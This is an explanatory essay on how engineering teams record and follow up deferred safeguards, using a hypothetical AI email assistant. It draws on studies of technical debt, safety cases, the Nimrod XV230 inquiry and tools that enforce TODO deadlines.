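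A company could test the effect of recording deferrals with a randomized experiment. At each release, an outside researcher would ask the engineers what they had put off, keep the list private, and choose at random which items go into the tracker. Detecting a rise in completion from 30% to 45% would take about 160 deferrals in each group, and more if many came from the same team. The interviews might remind engineers of the deferrals, which would make the tracker look less useful than it is. Leaving a serious safety gap out of the tracker for an experiment would also be hard to defend. Recording every deferral and sending reminders about a random half would avoid that problem, but it would measure the effect of reminders rather than of recording.

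No published study appears to have done either with deferred AI safeguards.

### Comments compared with issues

Researchers have instead compared debts recorded in different places. *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* reports a median repayment time of 25 hours for debts recorded in issues. In Hadoop, the median was 2.0 days for debts in issues and 159 days for those in code comments, which Maldonado and colleagues had tracked. In Camel, the medians were 0.9 and 18.2 days. The paper therefore advises developers who deliberately take on debt to report it in the tracker, on the grounds that this would speed up repayment.

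The 25-hour figure doesn't support that advice, though the advice may still be sound. The researchers excluded issues that were still open and issues they couldn't link to a code change, which removed most of the unresolved debts. Reviewers had also spotted 46% of the debts before the code was accepted, and a programmer who wants a change accepted has good reason to fix such a problem the same day. *Technical Debt in Pull Requests*, which covers code review in Apache projects, reports that developers resolved over 80% of the debts they discussed in review, so most of those debts were probably never deferred.

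Tomas knew about the missing log and chose to wait, which also makes it unusual among the debts in that sample. The researchers could identify who had created 84 of the debts, and the creators had reported only 11 of those themselves.

Larger and less selective samples give much longer times.

| Study | What it covered | Were open issues included? | Median time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* | 152 debts in two projects | No | 25 hours |
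| Xavier and colleagues, *Beyond the Code* | 286 issues in five projects | No | 16.7 days |
| Li and colleagues, *Technical Debt Management in OSS Projects* | 35,278 issues in 3,598 projects | Yes, but not in the median | 25 days |

Debt issues are also closed slightly less often than other issues, and more slowly. Li and colleagues found that developers had resolved 64.7% of debt issues, against 68.2% of all issues on GitHub. "Resolved" here means closed, and some debt issues were labeled "wontfix". In *Beyond the Code*, the median debt issue took 16.7 days to close, against 4.0 for other issues, even though the fixes changed about the same number of lines. Teams seem to give debt issues lower priority.

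A closed issue is better evidence of finished work than a comment that has disappeared. Tan and colleagues checked the code and found that developers had repaid most of the debts marked as resolved in the tracker. Missing or poor tests were the least likely to be repaid in the code, which suggests that the assistant's refusals in Hindi may remain untested.

Differences between comments and issues could arise because developers sort their debts before recording them. The developers in Xavier and colleagues' survey used comments for small, local or unimportant debts, and issues for debts that were important or needed tracking. One said that there should be an issue for any debt that "absolutely needs to be fixed". Sorting by importance would give issues a higher completion rate even if using a tracker had no effect. But developers also save issues for larger jobs, which take longer, so the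 sorting could make trackers look either more or less effective than they are.

The best evidence on this point comes from a study of TODO Bot, which automatically opened a GitHub issue for each new TODO comment, whether or not the developer thought it deserved one. *On the Adoption of a TODO Bot on GitHub* (Mohayeji, Ebert and colleagues, 2022) compared the lifespans of 6,364 comments written before projects adopted the bot with those of the issues it opened afterwards. Developers did not deal with the issues any faster than the comments. After the first five weeks, a comment was more likely to have been removed than an issue was to have been closed.

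Mohayeji and colleagues call that last difference not significant, although they give a p-value of 0.004, which would normally count as significant. They may mean that the difference was small. They also compared removed comments with closed issues, but a developer could finish a job, delete the comment and forget to close the issue. More than half of the projects had fewer than 50 commits, and about half had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so many were probably one-person efforts where nobody would learn anything new from an issue. The same bot might be more useful at a company that holds a weekly meeting about its issue tracker.

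Even so, this is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of making deferrals more visible, and it found no benefit in speed. It doesn't compare recording with not recording, because every shortcut in it was recorded in at least a comment.

### When recording takes the place of acting

Recording a deferred safeguard could also make people less likely to build it. Once Tomas has filed an issue, the missing log may feel dealt with, and a manager can point to the tracker as proof that the team takes the risk seriously. A reviewer who would have held up the release may accept a TODO instead, as in the case Kashiwa and colleagues described.

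Mohayeji and colleagues compared the month before and the month after 591 projects adopted the same bot, and found a small but statistically significant rise in the number of TODO comments. Developers may have deferred more work because filing it had become easier, or they may equally have deferred as much as before and become more willing to admit it. Comment counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second is closer to the researchers' own reading and would be an improvement.

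If recording encourages deferral, the completion rate is the wrong measure. Suppose a team needs ten safeguards for a release. Without a tracker, it builds eight in time and forgets the other two. With a tracker, it builds five in time, records the other five, and completes two of those over the following year. The completion rate for deferred safeguards rises from zero to 40%, but the system ends the year with seven safeguards instead of eight, and two of the seven were missing for months.

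Research on workplace safety and on law gives reason to worry that recording deferred work could become a substitute for doing it, but doesn't show that this happens with trackers. *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes what organisations do in the name of safety from preventing harm, and argues that these activities don't guarantee that harm is prevented. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) examines how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws. Many set up offices and written rules that displayed their attention to the law, whether or not hiring changed. A register of deferred safeguards could similarly display attention to safety if outsiders check only that it exists.

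Moral licensing is a psychological effect in which doing something good makes people feel freer to behave badly. In an experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), people who had first had the chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. By analogy, an engineer who has admitted a safety gap might feel less pressure to close it.

The evidence for moral licensing is shaky, however. Blanken and colleagues (2014) failed in three attempts to reproduce another well-known result, in which people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity or cooperated less. A meta-analysis of 91 studies by Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) found a modest average effect, but published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that the average is too high. These experiments also mostly concern a good deed followed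 by an unrelated choice. Tomas's record and the unbuilt log are parts of the same job, and recording that the log is missing could just as well make Tomas feel obliged to build it.

None of these researchers tested deferral records, so the idea that recording replaces acting is about as unproven as the idea that recording helps. A company could look for early signs that recording is replacing action by counting the safeguards in place at each release, as well as the issues it closes. If the tracker fills up while the number of safeguards falls, the team is probably using the tracker to put off work it used to do.

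## Deferred safeguards in safety cases

Unlike a code comment, a safety case links a missing safeguard to a specific safety claim and requires someone to sign the case while that claim is unsupported. If any written record can make a company confront the safeguards it has deferred, a safety case seems the most likely to do so. Engineers have long used safety cases for dangerous equipment.

According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, safety cases spread through British industry after a 1974 law set goals for workplace safety instead of prescribing a remedy for each known danger. They became compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, when an explosion and fires on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes the change as a shift of responsibility. Developers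 and operators once had to comply with a code, and now they have to argue that their systems are acceptably safe.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant declines harmful requests". *Evidence* is something people can check, such as test results. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Without the argument, a reader can't tell what each test result is supposed to establish.

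Many engineers draw the argument in *Goal Structuring Notation*, or GSN. Rectangles hold claims, which the notation calls goals, and circles hold evidence. Lines connect each claim to whatever supports it. Rounded boxes hold the context, meaning the conditions under which the claims apply. Here is a small case for the assistant's pilot, as a table instead of a drawing:

| Part of the case | What the team wrote | What supports it |
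|---|---|---|
| Context | 200 users at six firms, all working in English. The assistant can reply to emails but can't start new ones. | |
| Main claim | The assistant is acceptably safe for the pilot | The claims about refusals, recipients and misuse |
| Refusals | It declines harmful requests | Refusal tests in English |
| Recipients | It sends email only to people already in the conversation | Tests of the email tool |
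| Misuse | Staff can detect misuse of the assistant | The claims about reporting and tracing |
| Reporting | Users who see something odd can reach staff within an hour | A trial of the support line |
| Tracing | Staff can look up what the assistant sent and to whom | Nothing yet |

The missing log appears in the last row and weakens claims higher up. Staff can't reliably detect misuse if they can't look up what the assistant sent, so the claim about misuse is unsupported too, and the main claim is not fully supported. A director may still decide that this gap is acceptable for 200 users.

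### Marking what is unfinished

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a small diamond under a claim marks it as *undeveloped*, meaning the team has not yet supported it. Like a bare "TODO", the diamond doesn't show why the work is unfinished, who will do it or when.

An *assurance deficit* is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim, even one that already has evidence. Suppose the team tested refusals with 300 harmful requests that two engineers thought up in an afternoon. The results support the claim about refusals, but nobody knows how the assistant handles requests the engineers didn't think of. If the team records this as a deficit, it can either run more tests or explain why the doubt is tolerable. Fewer than half of the architects in Tang and colleagues' survey often recorded how certain they were that a design would work. A list of deficits would give teams a place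 to record such doubts.

A hazard log starts from the harm instead of the claim. The entry for the assistant might be:

> Hazard 6, that the assistant emails confidential text to an outsider, is open. The safeguard in place limits the assistant to replying within a conversation. Tomas plans to add a tool-call log by 1 June.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) sets rules for hazard logs on military projects. A hazard should stay "open" until somebody confirms that all the measures against it are satisfactorily in place. Each measure should have an owner, and the log's reports should distinguish measures in place from planned ones. Staff should never delete a hazard. If it no longer matters, they should close it and record why. An auditor can use a log kept this way to tell finished work from abandoned work, which isn't possible by searching a code base for removed comments.

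Under the rules, somebody should also formally declare, before equipment goes into use, that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British safety standard. In exceptional military circumstances, and under strict guidelines, they may make this declaration with some safety measures still outstanding.

The argument and the hazard log can become inconsistent. Kelly, in an article that the Military Aviation Authority summarises, warns against a safety case that claims "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and simply refers the reader to the hazard log for proof, when the record in the log is messier. If the assistant team did this, a director who looked only at the diagram would see a supported claim even though Hazard 6 was still open in another file.

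### When the assistant can email anyone

Even an accurate safety case goes out of date. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001), Kelly and McDermid drew on published work and conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce to find out why updating one is hard. Small changes look harmless, and their indirect effects are hard to see in a long text. Often nobody wrote down the assumptions behind a claim, so working out what a change affects takes a lot of investigation. Kelly and McDermid propose a five-step method for finding the damage a change does to the argument and repairing it.

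Suppose that in May the team lets the assistant write new emails to any address, where before it could only reply.

The first step is to recognise that something the safety case depends on has changed. A new tool is easy to spot if the engineer who adds it knows there is a safety case. Other changes are harder to notice. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety case may assume that drivers act on the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it without thinking. The assumption then fails even though the train hasn't changed. The equivalent for the assistant would be users who start clicking "send" without reading its drafts.

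The team then finds the part of the argument that the change contradicts and draws a cross over it. In this example, that part is the context statement that the assistant can't start new emails.

Next the team traces the consequences through the diagram. If a piece of evidence or a claim changes, everything connected to it comes into question, including the claims it supports. A change of context reaches further, because it calls into question the claims made in that context and all the narrower claims beneath them. For the assistant, this means the whole case:

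| Claim | What the new power does to it |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Doubtful. Nobody has tested whether the assistant will write a threat to a stranger. |
| Recipients | False. |
| Reporting | Weaker. A stranger who gets an email by mistake has never heard of the support line. |
| Tracing | Still unsupported, and it matters more. |

These rules deliberately flag everything that could be affected, and an engineer has to decide which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid suggest writing down the reason whenever the engineer decides that a flagged claim is fine, so later readers know somebody considered it.

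The last row of the table shows how easily the method could miss a deferred safeguard. The claim about tracing has no evidence, so no failed test can lead anyone back to it. The new power leads the team back to the claim only because they wrote "can't start new ones" in the context. If the context had mentioned only the 200 users, a team following the rules could have rewritten the claim about recipients and rerun the email tests without reconsidering the missing log.

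In the fourth step, the team chooses a repair. Kelly and McDermid ask whether the team can weaken the claim, restrict the context or find more evidence. For the assistant, the team could promise only to trace replies, limit new emails to colleagues at the user's firm, or build the log.

Kelly and McDermid allow a team to postpone repairing a safety case. Their main example is a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor and has to respond within 5 seconds. Code analysis put its slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Someone then discovers a flaw in the analysis tool. The engineers could accept a weaker argument, save the repair for a later batch of changes, or rerun the analysis with the corrected tool, which Kelly and McDermid think is probably the best choice.

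Waiting is defensible for the reactor's timing analysis because the tests still support the claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare. Kelly and McDermid recommend building arguments with such margins, and with independent kinds of evidence, so that they still hold after a change. The assistant's claim about tracing has neither, so deferral leaves it with no support at all. That is a good reason to treat it more strictly than the timing analysis.

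Finally, the team rebuilds the argument from the top down. Suppose the team limits new emails to colleagues. It rewrites the context and checks that it still believes the main claim. It then changes the claim about recipients to include colleagues and tests that the email tool enforces the limit. The claim about tracing stays open, with a note that nobody may lift the limit until Tomas has built the log.

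Adding a deferred safeguard can create new risks. If the team builds the log, it will contain the text of customers' emails, so the safety case will need a new claim about who can read it. The team then has to trace the log's effects, as it did for the new power.

Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that a diagram records only some of the dependencies between parts of a safety case. In their experience, anything beyond a trivial example also needs software to track the effects. The procedure is sensible, but their paper doesn't measure its benefits. It explains the method through worked examples and doesn't compare teams that use it with teams that don't.

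### How engineers keep the evidence current

The best source on everyday practice is *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016), an online survey about how people work out what a change does to the evidence that a system is safe. It received 97 valid responses from 28 countries, covering 16 fields of application and 47 safety standards. Respondents most often did this work entirely by hand, and the difficulty they mentioned most was poor software support. They did not report using any one commercial tool for every type of evidence. An earlier survey of 52 practitioners also found that they mostly managed changes to safety evidence by hand.

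Most safety standards require this kind of analysis, but de la Vara and colleagues point out that the standards don't explain in detail how to do it, and some don't make clear when to do it. They conclude that companies should probably manage changes to safety cases better.

The survey may still make the industry look better than it is. It was open to people who had been involved in this kind of analysis, so a company that never checks its safety case after a change would have had nobody eligible to respond. Respondents also did the analysis most often while developing a system, whereas a deferred safeguard is due after release. This may simply be because systems change more during development, or it could be because attention drops once customers start to depend on the assistant.

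*Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of methods, describes manual maintenance in industry as error-prone and expensive. Several research groups have proposed ways to automate part of the work, but the review found that their methods flag more of a safety case than a change affects. Kelly and McDermid chose to err in this direction because checking a sound claim is safer than missing a broken one. But engineers who regularly dismiss false alarms may start dismissing real ones out of habit.

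The time needed to review the argument matters for a product that changes as fast as the assistant. If each review takes two hours and the tools change every week, the reviews from March to August would take about 52 hours. Building the log would take three days, or 24 hours. The team would spend about twice as long keeping its account of the missing safeguard accurate as it would spend building the safeguard. In practice, it would probably let the safety case go out of date or check it only before big releases.

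### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't get to and that had no fire suppression system. The aircraft's safety case had listed the danger from that pipe as Hazard H73 and left it open.

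Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the review's executive summary (republished by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

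BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures can't be added together, because hazard H73 was both. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation that somebody do further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state, and gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the job was complete.

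The ministry's team could have learned this from the reports but did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ agreed to the sign-off without reading any of them. The final scene in Haddon-Cave's speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), is a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, its home base, knew that the safety case existed. They would have had trouble consulting it anyway, because the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, according to the Military Aviation Authority.

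After the handover, the ministry's team reviewed the outstanding risks and classed H73 as "Tolerable", but Haddon-Cave judged that it plainly was not. The hazard's record now looked more complete than when BAE Systems had left it open, but the fire risk remained. The team's decision resembles that of a director who formally accepts that the assistant will have no log, except that the team had misjudged the risk it was accepting.

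In November 2004, a hot-air duct of the type covered by H73 ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. In Kelly and McDermid's terms, the rupture was a challenge to the safety case from operating experience. Haddon-Cave wrote that it should have been a wake-up call.

Parts of the safety case were simply false. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of them:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
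|---|---|
| The area had systems to detect and put out fires | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout a flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

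Mechanics and aircrew would probably have corrected most of these statements in an afternoon, had anyone asked them.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk, that somebody would then have dealt with it, and that XV230 would not have been lost. The review also found older causes. Designers had introduced flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and budget cuts and reorganisation between 1998 and 2006 had drawn the ministry's attention away from safety. The aircraft's replacement was years late, and without that delay XV230 would probably have retired before the fire.

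In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures. However, the company said that the physical cause of the crash "will never finally be determined", according to *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, a news item on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site.

### Did recording the hazard make things worse?

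On Haddon-Cave's findings, the trouble in the Nimrod case was careless work and concealment. BAE Systems hadn't properly assessed H73 and didn't disclose how much it had left open, the other two organisations failed to check its work properly, and the ministry's team later misjudged the risk. The people who signed the safety case without reading it were reassured by the impression that the work was complete, and by a belief shared by everyone involved that an aircraft with 30 years of flying behind it was "safe anyway". The entry for H73 can't have reassured them, so the case doesn't prove that people relax once a danger is on a list.

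The false entries are better evidence that a record can do harm. The Military Aviation Authority suggests that the claim about a fire-suppression system could have discouraged people from thinking harder about the hazard. That is plausible, since anyone who believed the claim would have had less reason to worry about a fire there. But this is an argument against recording safeguards that don't exist, not against disclosing those a team has postponed.

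In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave argued more broadly that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. His view deserves consideration because he spent two years studying the subject, but it is a judgement about a whole system, with no comparison to show what would have happened otherwise. The Nimrod's history offers a rough comparison. The oldest of the design flaws had been in the aircraft for about three decades before anyone drew up this safety case, and nobody had removed the danger in that time either.

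Inquiries also study accidents, and nobody has published a matching count of open hazards for aircraft that flew safely until they retired. It is therefore impossible to tell whether 40% was unusual. Many safety cases may contain long lists of open items that never hurt anyone. XV230 shows that a hazard can have a numbered entry in a safety case and still go unrepaired until it kills people, but not how often this happens.

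### Tying claims to live measurements

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases* for advanced AI, borrowing the idea from self-driving cars. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case, and software compares the claims with the latest data, so that people can revise the case when a claim no longer holds. Finding outdated claims then depends less on somebody deciding to read the case. They demonstrated the method on a template for arguing about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

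For the assistant, the indicators might be:

| What the safety case states | What the software measures | When it alerts the team |
|---|---|---|
| Only 200 pilot users have access | Active accounts | Above 200 |
| All users work in English | Share of requests in other languages | Above 1% |
| Staff can look up what the assistant sent | Share of sent emails with an entry in the log | Below 99.9% |

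The first two would take little effort and be useful immediately. If somebody at the Lagos office writes to the assistant in Yoruba, the team can find out that day, without waiting for a complaint or for a salesperson to remember an old decision record. The third has nothing to measure until Tomas builds the log, and the team would learn nothing from a red "no data" display because they already know the log doesn't exist.

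Indicators are therefore better at checking the assumptions that make a deferral acceptable than at checking the safeguard itself. Once the log exists, the software could report that 99.95% of emails have an entry even if nobody reads the log. A team may also respond to an alert at 201 users by raising the limit to 300. Whether the team thinks that change through depends on who has to approve it.

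Lee and colleagues want to make live measurement a routine part of a safety case. They describe software that would update the case after each round of design or testing, a tool for outside reviewers to check it, and a registry of verified versions. They also explain why older kinds of safety case are not enough for AI. Engineers design an aircraft's control system to a specification, so they can list the ways it might fail before it flies. Lee and colleagues grant that older safety cases already deal with uncertain risks and with systems that drift in use, but they identify three further problems with AI.

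People discover what a model can do after training it, and some behaviour appears only under conditions close to real use. The assistant team can't mark a claim as undeveloped if nobody has realised the claim is needed. For example, when the assistant gained the ability to write to strangers, it may also have become good at impersonating the user, and no row in the safety case covers that.

There is also often no right answer to test against, so developers rely on comparisons such as "no worse than the present system". That argument would be hard to make for the missing log, because the office workers who sent these emails before the assistant also made mistakes but could usually remember whom they had written to.

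Finally, many AI products depend on a model that another company runs and can update without notice. A team may sign a safety case for one model and be running a slightly different one days later. An indicator tied to the version number would catch this only if the supplier changes the number. The team could instead rerun a small set of refusal tests every night, which would catch some changes whoever made them. It already has tests for refusals, at least in English, but it can't test a deferred safeguard this way because the safeguard hasn't been built.

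Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. The example shows how to apply the approach, but it is not evidence that the approach prevents harm.

### The charge of confirmation bias

Safety cases seem to encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Their writers start with the claim that "the assistant is acceptably safe" and then look for support. The writers usually work for a company that wants to release the product, and a reviewer who reads their argument starts from their view of the problem.

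Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about military safety cases, without using the term. They argued that the equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be, and so became self-fulfilling. GSN could make this worse, because its diagrams start with the conclusion. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams that were yards long, and warned of "false comfort in complexity". Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had earlier heard that railway companies wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations, and that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

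A missing safeguard is especially easy to explain away. Kelly describes the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is fixed, when it is too late or too expensive to change anything. They typically admit that something doesn't quite work as intended, but argue that something else makes it OK. The assistant team could easily write that it can't trace misdirected emails, but that its users are careful.

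Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them. He recommended that they be short, that the people who run the equipment help to write them, and that they be renamed "Risk Cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety. He also took up advice from McDermid and Kelly that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and indicate where more work is needed, because no system is absolutely safe and organisations normally release systems with limitations. Under that advice, an open claim about tracing belongs in the assistant's safety case, and a case with no open claims would be suspicious.

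This answers the complaint that safety cases must be biased better than it answers the complaint that they usually are. The Military Aviation Authority, created as a result of the review, later audited safety cases and found that people still had a poor understanding of what a robust one required. Too often, they had collected the evidence without an argument to connect it. The architects in Tang and colleagues' study documented the weaknesses of their designs less often than anything else on the list, which suggests that engineers may not volunteer them just because a template has a space for them.

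Kelly recommends finding people with the skill to attack the argument, something he thinks organisations often overlook. The assistant team wouldn't need an expert for this. It could ask Priya to have the assistant email a harmless fake secret to an outside address, then time how long the rest of the team takes to find out where it went.

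## Owners, deadlines and release gates

Asking Priya to send a fake secret would show whether staff can trace a leaked email, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to build the log. The issue in the tracker comes closer to doing that, because it gives Tomas a deadline of 1 June. But if Tomas spent May on a feature for the largest customer, somebody could move the deadline to 1 September, and the assistant would go on sending email without a log.

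### What the June deadline needs behind it

A record becomes an obligation when it has a named owner, a closing condition, a budget, a consequence if the deadline passes, and a check that somebody did the work. The assistant team's issue has only a named owner, a closing condition, and part of a budget.

| | In the tracker in March | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Tomas | Tomas, or the head of the team if Tomas leaves |
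| Closing condition | 1 June | 1 June or the first user outside the pilot, whichever comes first |
| Budget | An estimate of three days | Three days set aside in the plan for May |
| Consequence | None | From 2 June the assistant can draft emails but can't send them |
| Check | Tomas closes the issue | A colleague who didn't build the log uses it to trace a test email |

The owner has to be one person. Teams often agree that everybody will remember a task, and then nobody does it. Wiese's guide lists this first among the typical mistakes in managing technical debt and recommends a "technical debt manager" who keeps reminding the others. The owner also needs some power. In the drone project, the Safety Master could refuse to call a release safe at the end-of-sprint check, whereas Tomas can only ask for time.

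The closing condition needs both a date and an event. A release gate stops the company from selling the assistant to a seventh firm, but it doesn't help people whose emails the assistant already handles. If sales are slow, the company might never reach the gate, and the pilot could run for two years without a log. A date limits that delay. The gate is still needed in case sales are fast and the company signs 5,000 users in April, before the deadline.

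An estimate of three days becomes a budget only when somebody gives up three days of other work. Wiese describes two ways to find the time. A team under heavy pressure from customers can reserve a fixed share of every sprint for repaying debt. Under the "polluter pays" method, a project that takes on debt to meet a deadline has to repay it after shipping. The second method suits the log better because the launch created the gap, and its managers would have to plan for the three days themselves.

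The consequence should take effect unless somebody acts to stop it, and it should reduce the exposure. Draft-only mode does both, because a person then sees the address before anything is sent. A milder penalty is more useful than a severe one if the company would only impose the milder one. Shutting the assistant down completely would protect people better, but everyone on the team would know that no manager would do that to six paying customers over three days' work.

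### Debt cards and the containability test

Wallich and Douglas propose a register of six-part "debt cards", one for each safety claim that the developer can't yet support. They illustrate the format with two cards for the same product, which begins as a chatbot and becomes an agent. A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only after a person acts on it, whereas an agent can do the harm itself. A gap that was tolerable before the upgrade may therefore be intolerable after it, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

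Their test for whether a harm is containable compares three lengths of time:

> time to harm > time to detect + time to respond

If the inequality holds, staff can notice the problem and stop it before anyone gets hurt. On the second card, harm occurs within minutes but detection takes days, so the inequality fails however quickly staff respond.

The assistant fails in the same way. Suppose an outsider reads a misdirected email five minutes after the assistant sends it. The company hears about it four days later, and staff need an hour to switch off sending. These invented figures show what various safeguards would change:

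| Safeguard | Time to harm | Time to detect | Time to respond | Containable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the company waits for complaints | 5 minutes | 4 days | 1 hour | No |
| A log that somebody reads on Fridays | 5 minutes | Up to 7 days | 1 hour | No |
| A log with an automatic alert | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| The same alert, with outgoing mail held for 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |

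The log Tomas has promised would not pass the test by itself, because it would come too late to prevent the leak. Holding emails for half an hour changes the result in the last row, and the team might be able to add that delay in an afternoon.

The test depends on typical times, which can mislead. If the alert detects only half of all leaks, the company will still learn about the other half from complaints, and for those the answer in the last row is "no". Response times also depend on when staff are awake and available. Ten minutes is plausible on a Tuesday morning but not on a Sunday night, when the assistant still sends email.

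Even so, the test uses numbers that an engineer can measure in a drill, which is easier than estimating the probability of a rare leak. It also gives the team a reason to treat some deferrals more strictly than others. A deadline three months away may be reasonable for a containable harm, but a harm that can't be contained requires a restriction on use from the first day, such as the drone team's ban on overlapping routes.

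The register is still a proposal. Wallich and Douglas report no trial in which a developer kept such cards, so nobody knows whether people would fill them in honestly or whether a failed test would delay a release.

### Notes that wait for an event

Some programmers already write closing conditions into their comments. Maipradit, Treude and colleagues call these comments "on-hold" because the author is waiting for an event or someone else's work. One of their examples, about a fault in Adobe's PDF reader, says developers can remove a workaround after 26 June 2013. Across 15 projects, they found that 293 of 5,529 comments admitting technical debt, or about 5%, were on-hold, so most deferrals in code have no stated end.

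If a program could find these notes and watch for the events, nobody would have to remember to check. The first classifier was only moderately good at finding the notes. About 63% of those it flagged were really on hold, and it caught 68% of all the on-hold notes. On projects it hadn't trained on, those figures fell to 36% and 40%, and in one project, Gerrit, it found none.

The program also has to work out what must happen before the work described in a note can go ahead. It could extract a specific date, version or bug number from only 80 of the 293 on-hold notes, about 27%. Others contained nothing it could look up. In one, the writer called a piece of code "crap" that was needed to get around a bug in another product, but didn't identify the bug.

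Notes that mention a numbered issue are easier to handle. In *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020) collected 1,530 such comments from ten projects and judged by hand that 133 were on hold, meaning they were waiting for the issue to be resolved. The rest mentioned an issue only as background. The researchers' classifier was right about 79% of the comments it flagged and found 70% of the on-hold ones. A program can then check the tracker to see whether the issue in a flagged comment is closed.

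In the same study, developers had removed 93 of the 133 notes, 30 of them after the relevant issue had closed. They removed about 53% of those 30 on the day the issue closed, which suggests that someone was watching for the closure, but 13% stayed for more than a year afterward.

These percentages slightly overstate how promptly developers acted, because they leave out notes that were still in the code. Another ten notes depended on issues that had already closed. Adding them gives 40 notes whose event had happened, of which about 16, or 40%, disappeared the same day.

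Developers removed another 54 notes before the issue cited in each one had closed. Some may have found a way to do the work sooner, and others may have fixed both problems in one change and closed the issue later. Either way, a comment saying "after this issue closes" didn't determine when developers acted.

The researchers reported six of the overdue notes to Hadoop's developers, who had replied about two by the time the paper appeared. In one case, the work was already finished and only the comment was left. In the other, the developers agreed that the work was due but found it bigger than expected and wanted to discuss it separately. Developers still need time to do the work that an alert reminds them of.

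### Notes that run as code

Programmers can write the condition as code so that a program doesn't have to interpret a note. *Executable Trigger-Action Comments* (Nie, Rai and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for this called TrigIt. The programmer writes a *trigger*, such as "the project now uses Java 8", and an action to take when it becomes true. TrigIt checks the triggers at every *build*, the step that turns source code into a working program. It can warn the developers, change the compiled program or propose a change to the source code.

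Nie and colleagues searched eight open-source projects and judged 256 TODO comments to have a trigger and an action. They rewrote 20 of the clearest for TrigIt, which added about three seconds or less to each build. Some triggers were true from the start because the events had already happened and nobody had noticed or acted. They list six comments whose triggers had come true, and developers had done nothing about four of them.

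They reported five cases to the developers and got replies within hours. One developer made the change at once and wrote, "Thank you for the reminder!" Another agreed that the work was due and asked for volunteers. In the other three cases, the developers explained that the author had worded the comment imprecisely. One project, for instance, had adopted Java 8 for its tests but not for its main code.

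Two of the five alerts were right and three were too early. Five alerts is a tiny sample, but the problem is general. Suppose the assistant team writes a trigger for "more than 200 users", and the company then gives one pilot user a shared mailbox that 50 colleagues can write from. The count stays at 200, so the trigger doesn't fire, but a person reading the decision record would probably see that the assumption had failed.

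Dates leave less room for misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues mention `todo_or_die`, which makes a program break once a TODO comment's date has passed. Another tool, `do_by`, raises an error that names the late task. According to its documentation, programmers soon start to ignore a list of old TODOs that merely appears every time they run their tests. The documentation also mentions checking dates automatically and failing the build when one has passed.

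This kind of alarm may reach the wrong person. In *Rule proposal* on GitHub, the developer sindresorhus suggested adding TODO expiry dates to a tool that checks code for common mistakes. Another programmer asked whether it was fair for a random contributor to get a report about an unfamiliar TODO just because it had expired that day. On the assistant team, that contributor might be a new engineer fixing a typo on 2 June.

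A failed build also stops the team from releasing changes, including urgent security fixes, while the version that customers already have keeps sending email. The engineer with the typo can get round the block in ten seconds by changing the date, which might even be the responsible choice if an urgent fix is waiting.

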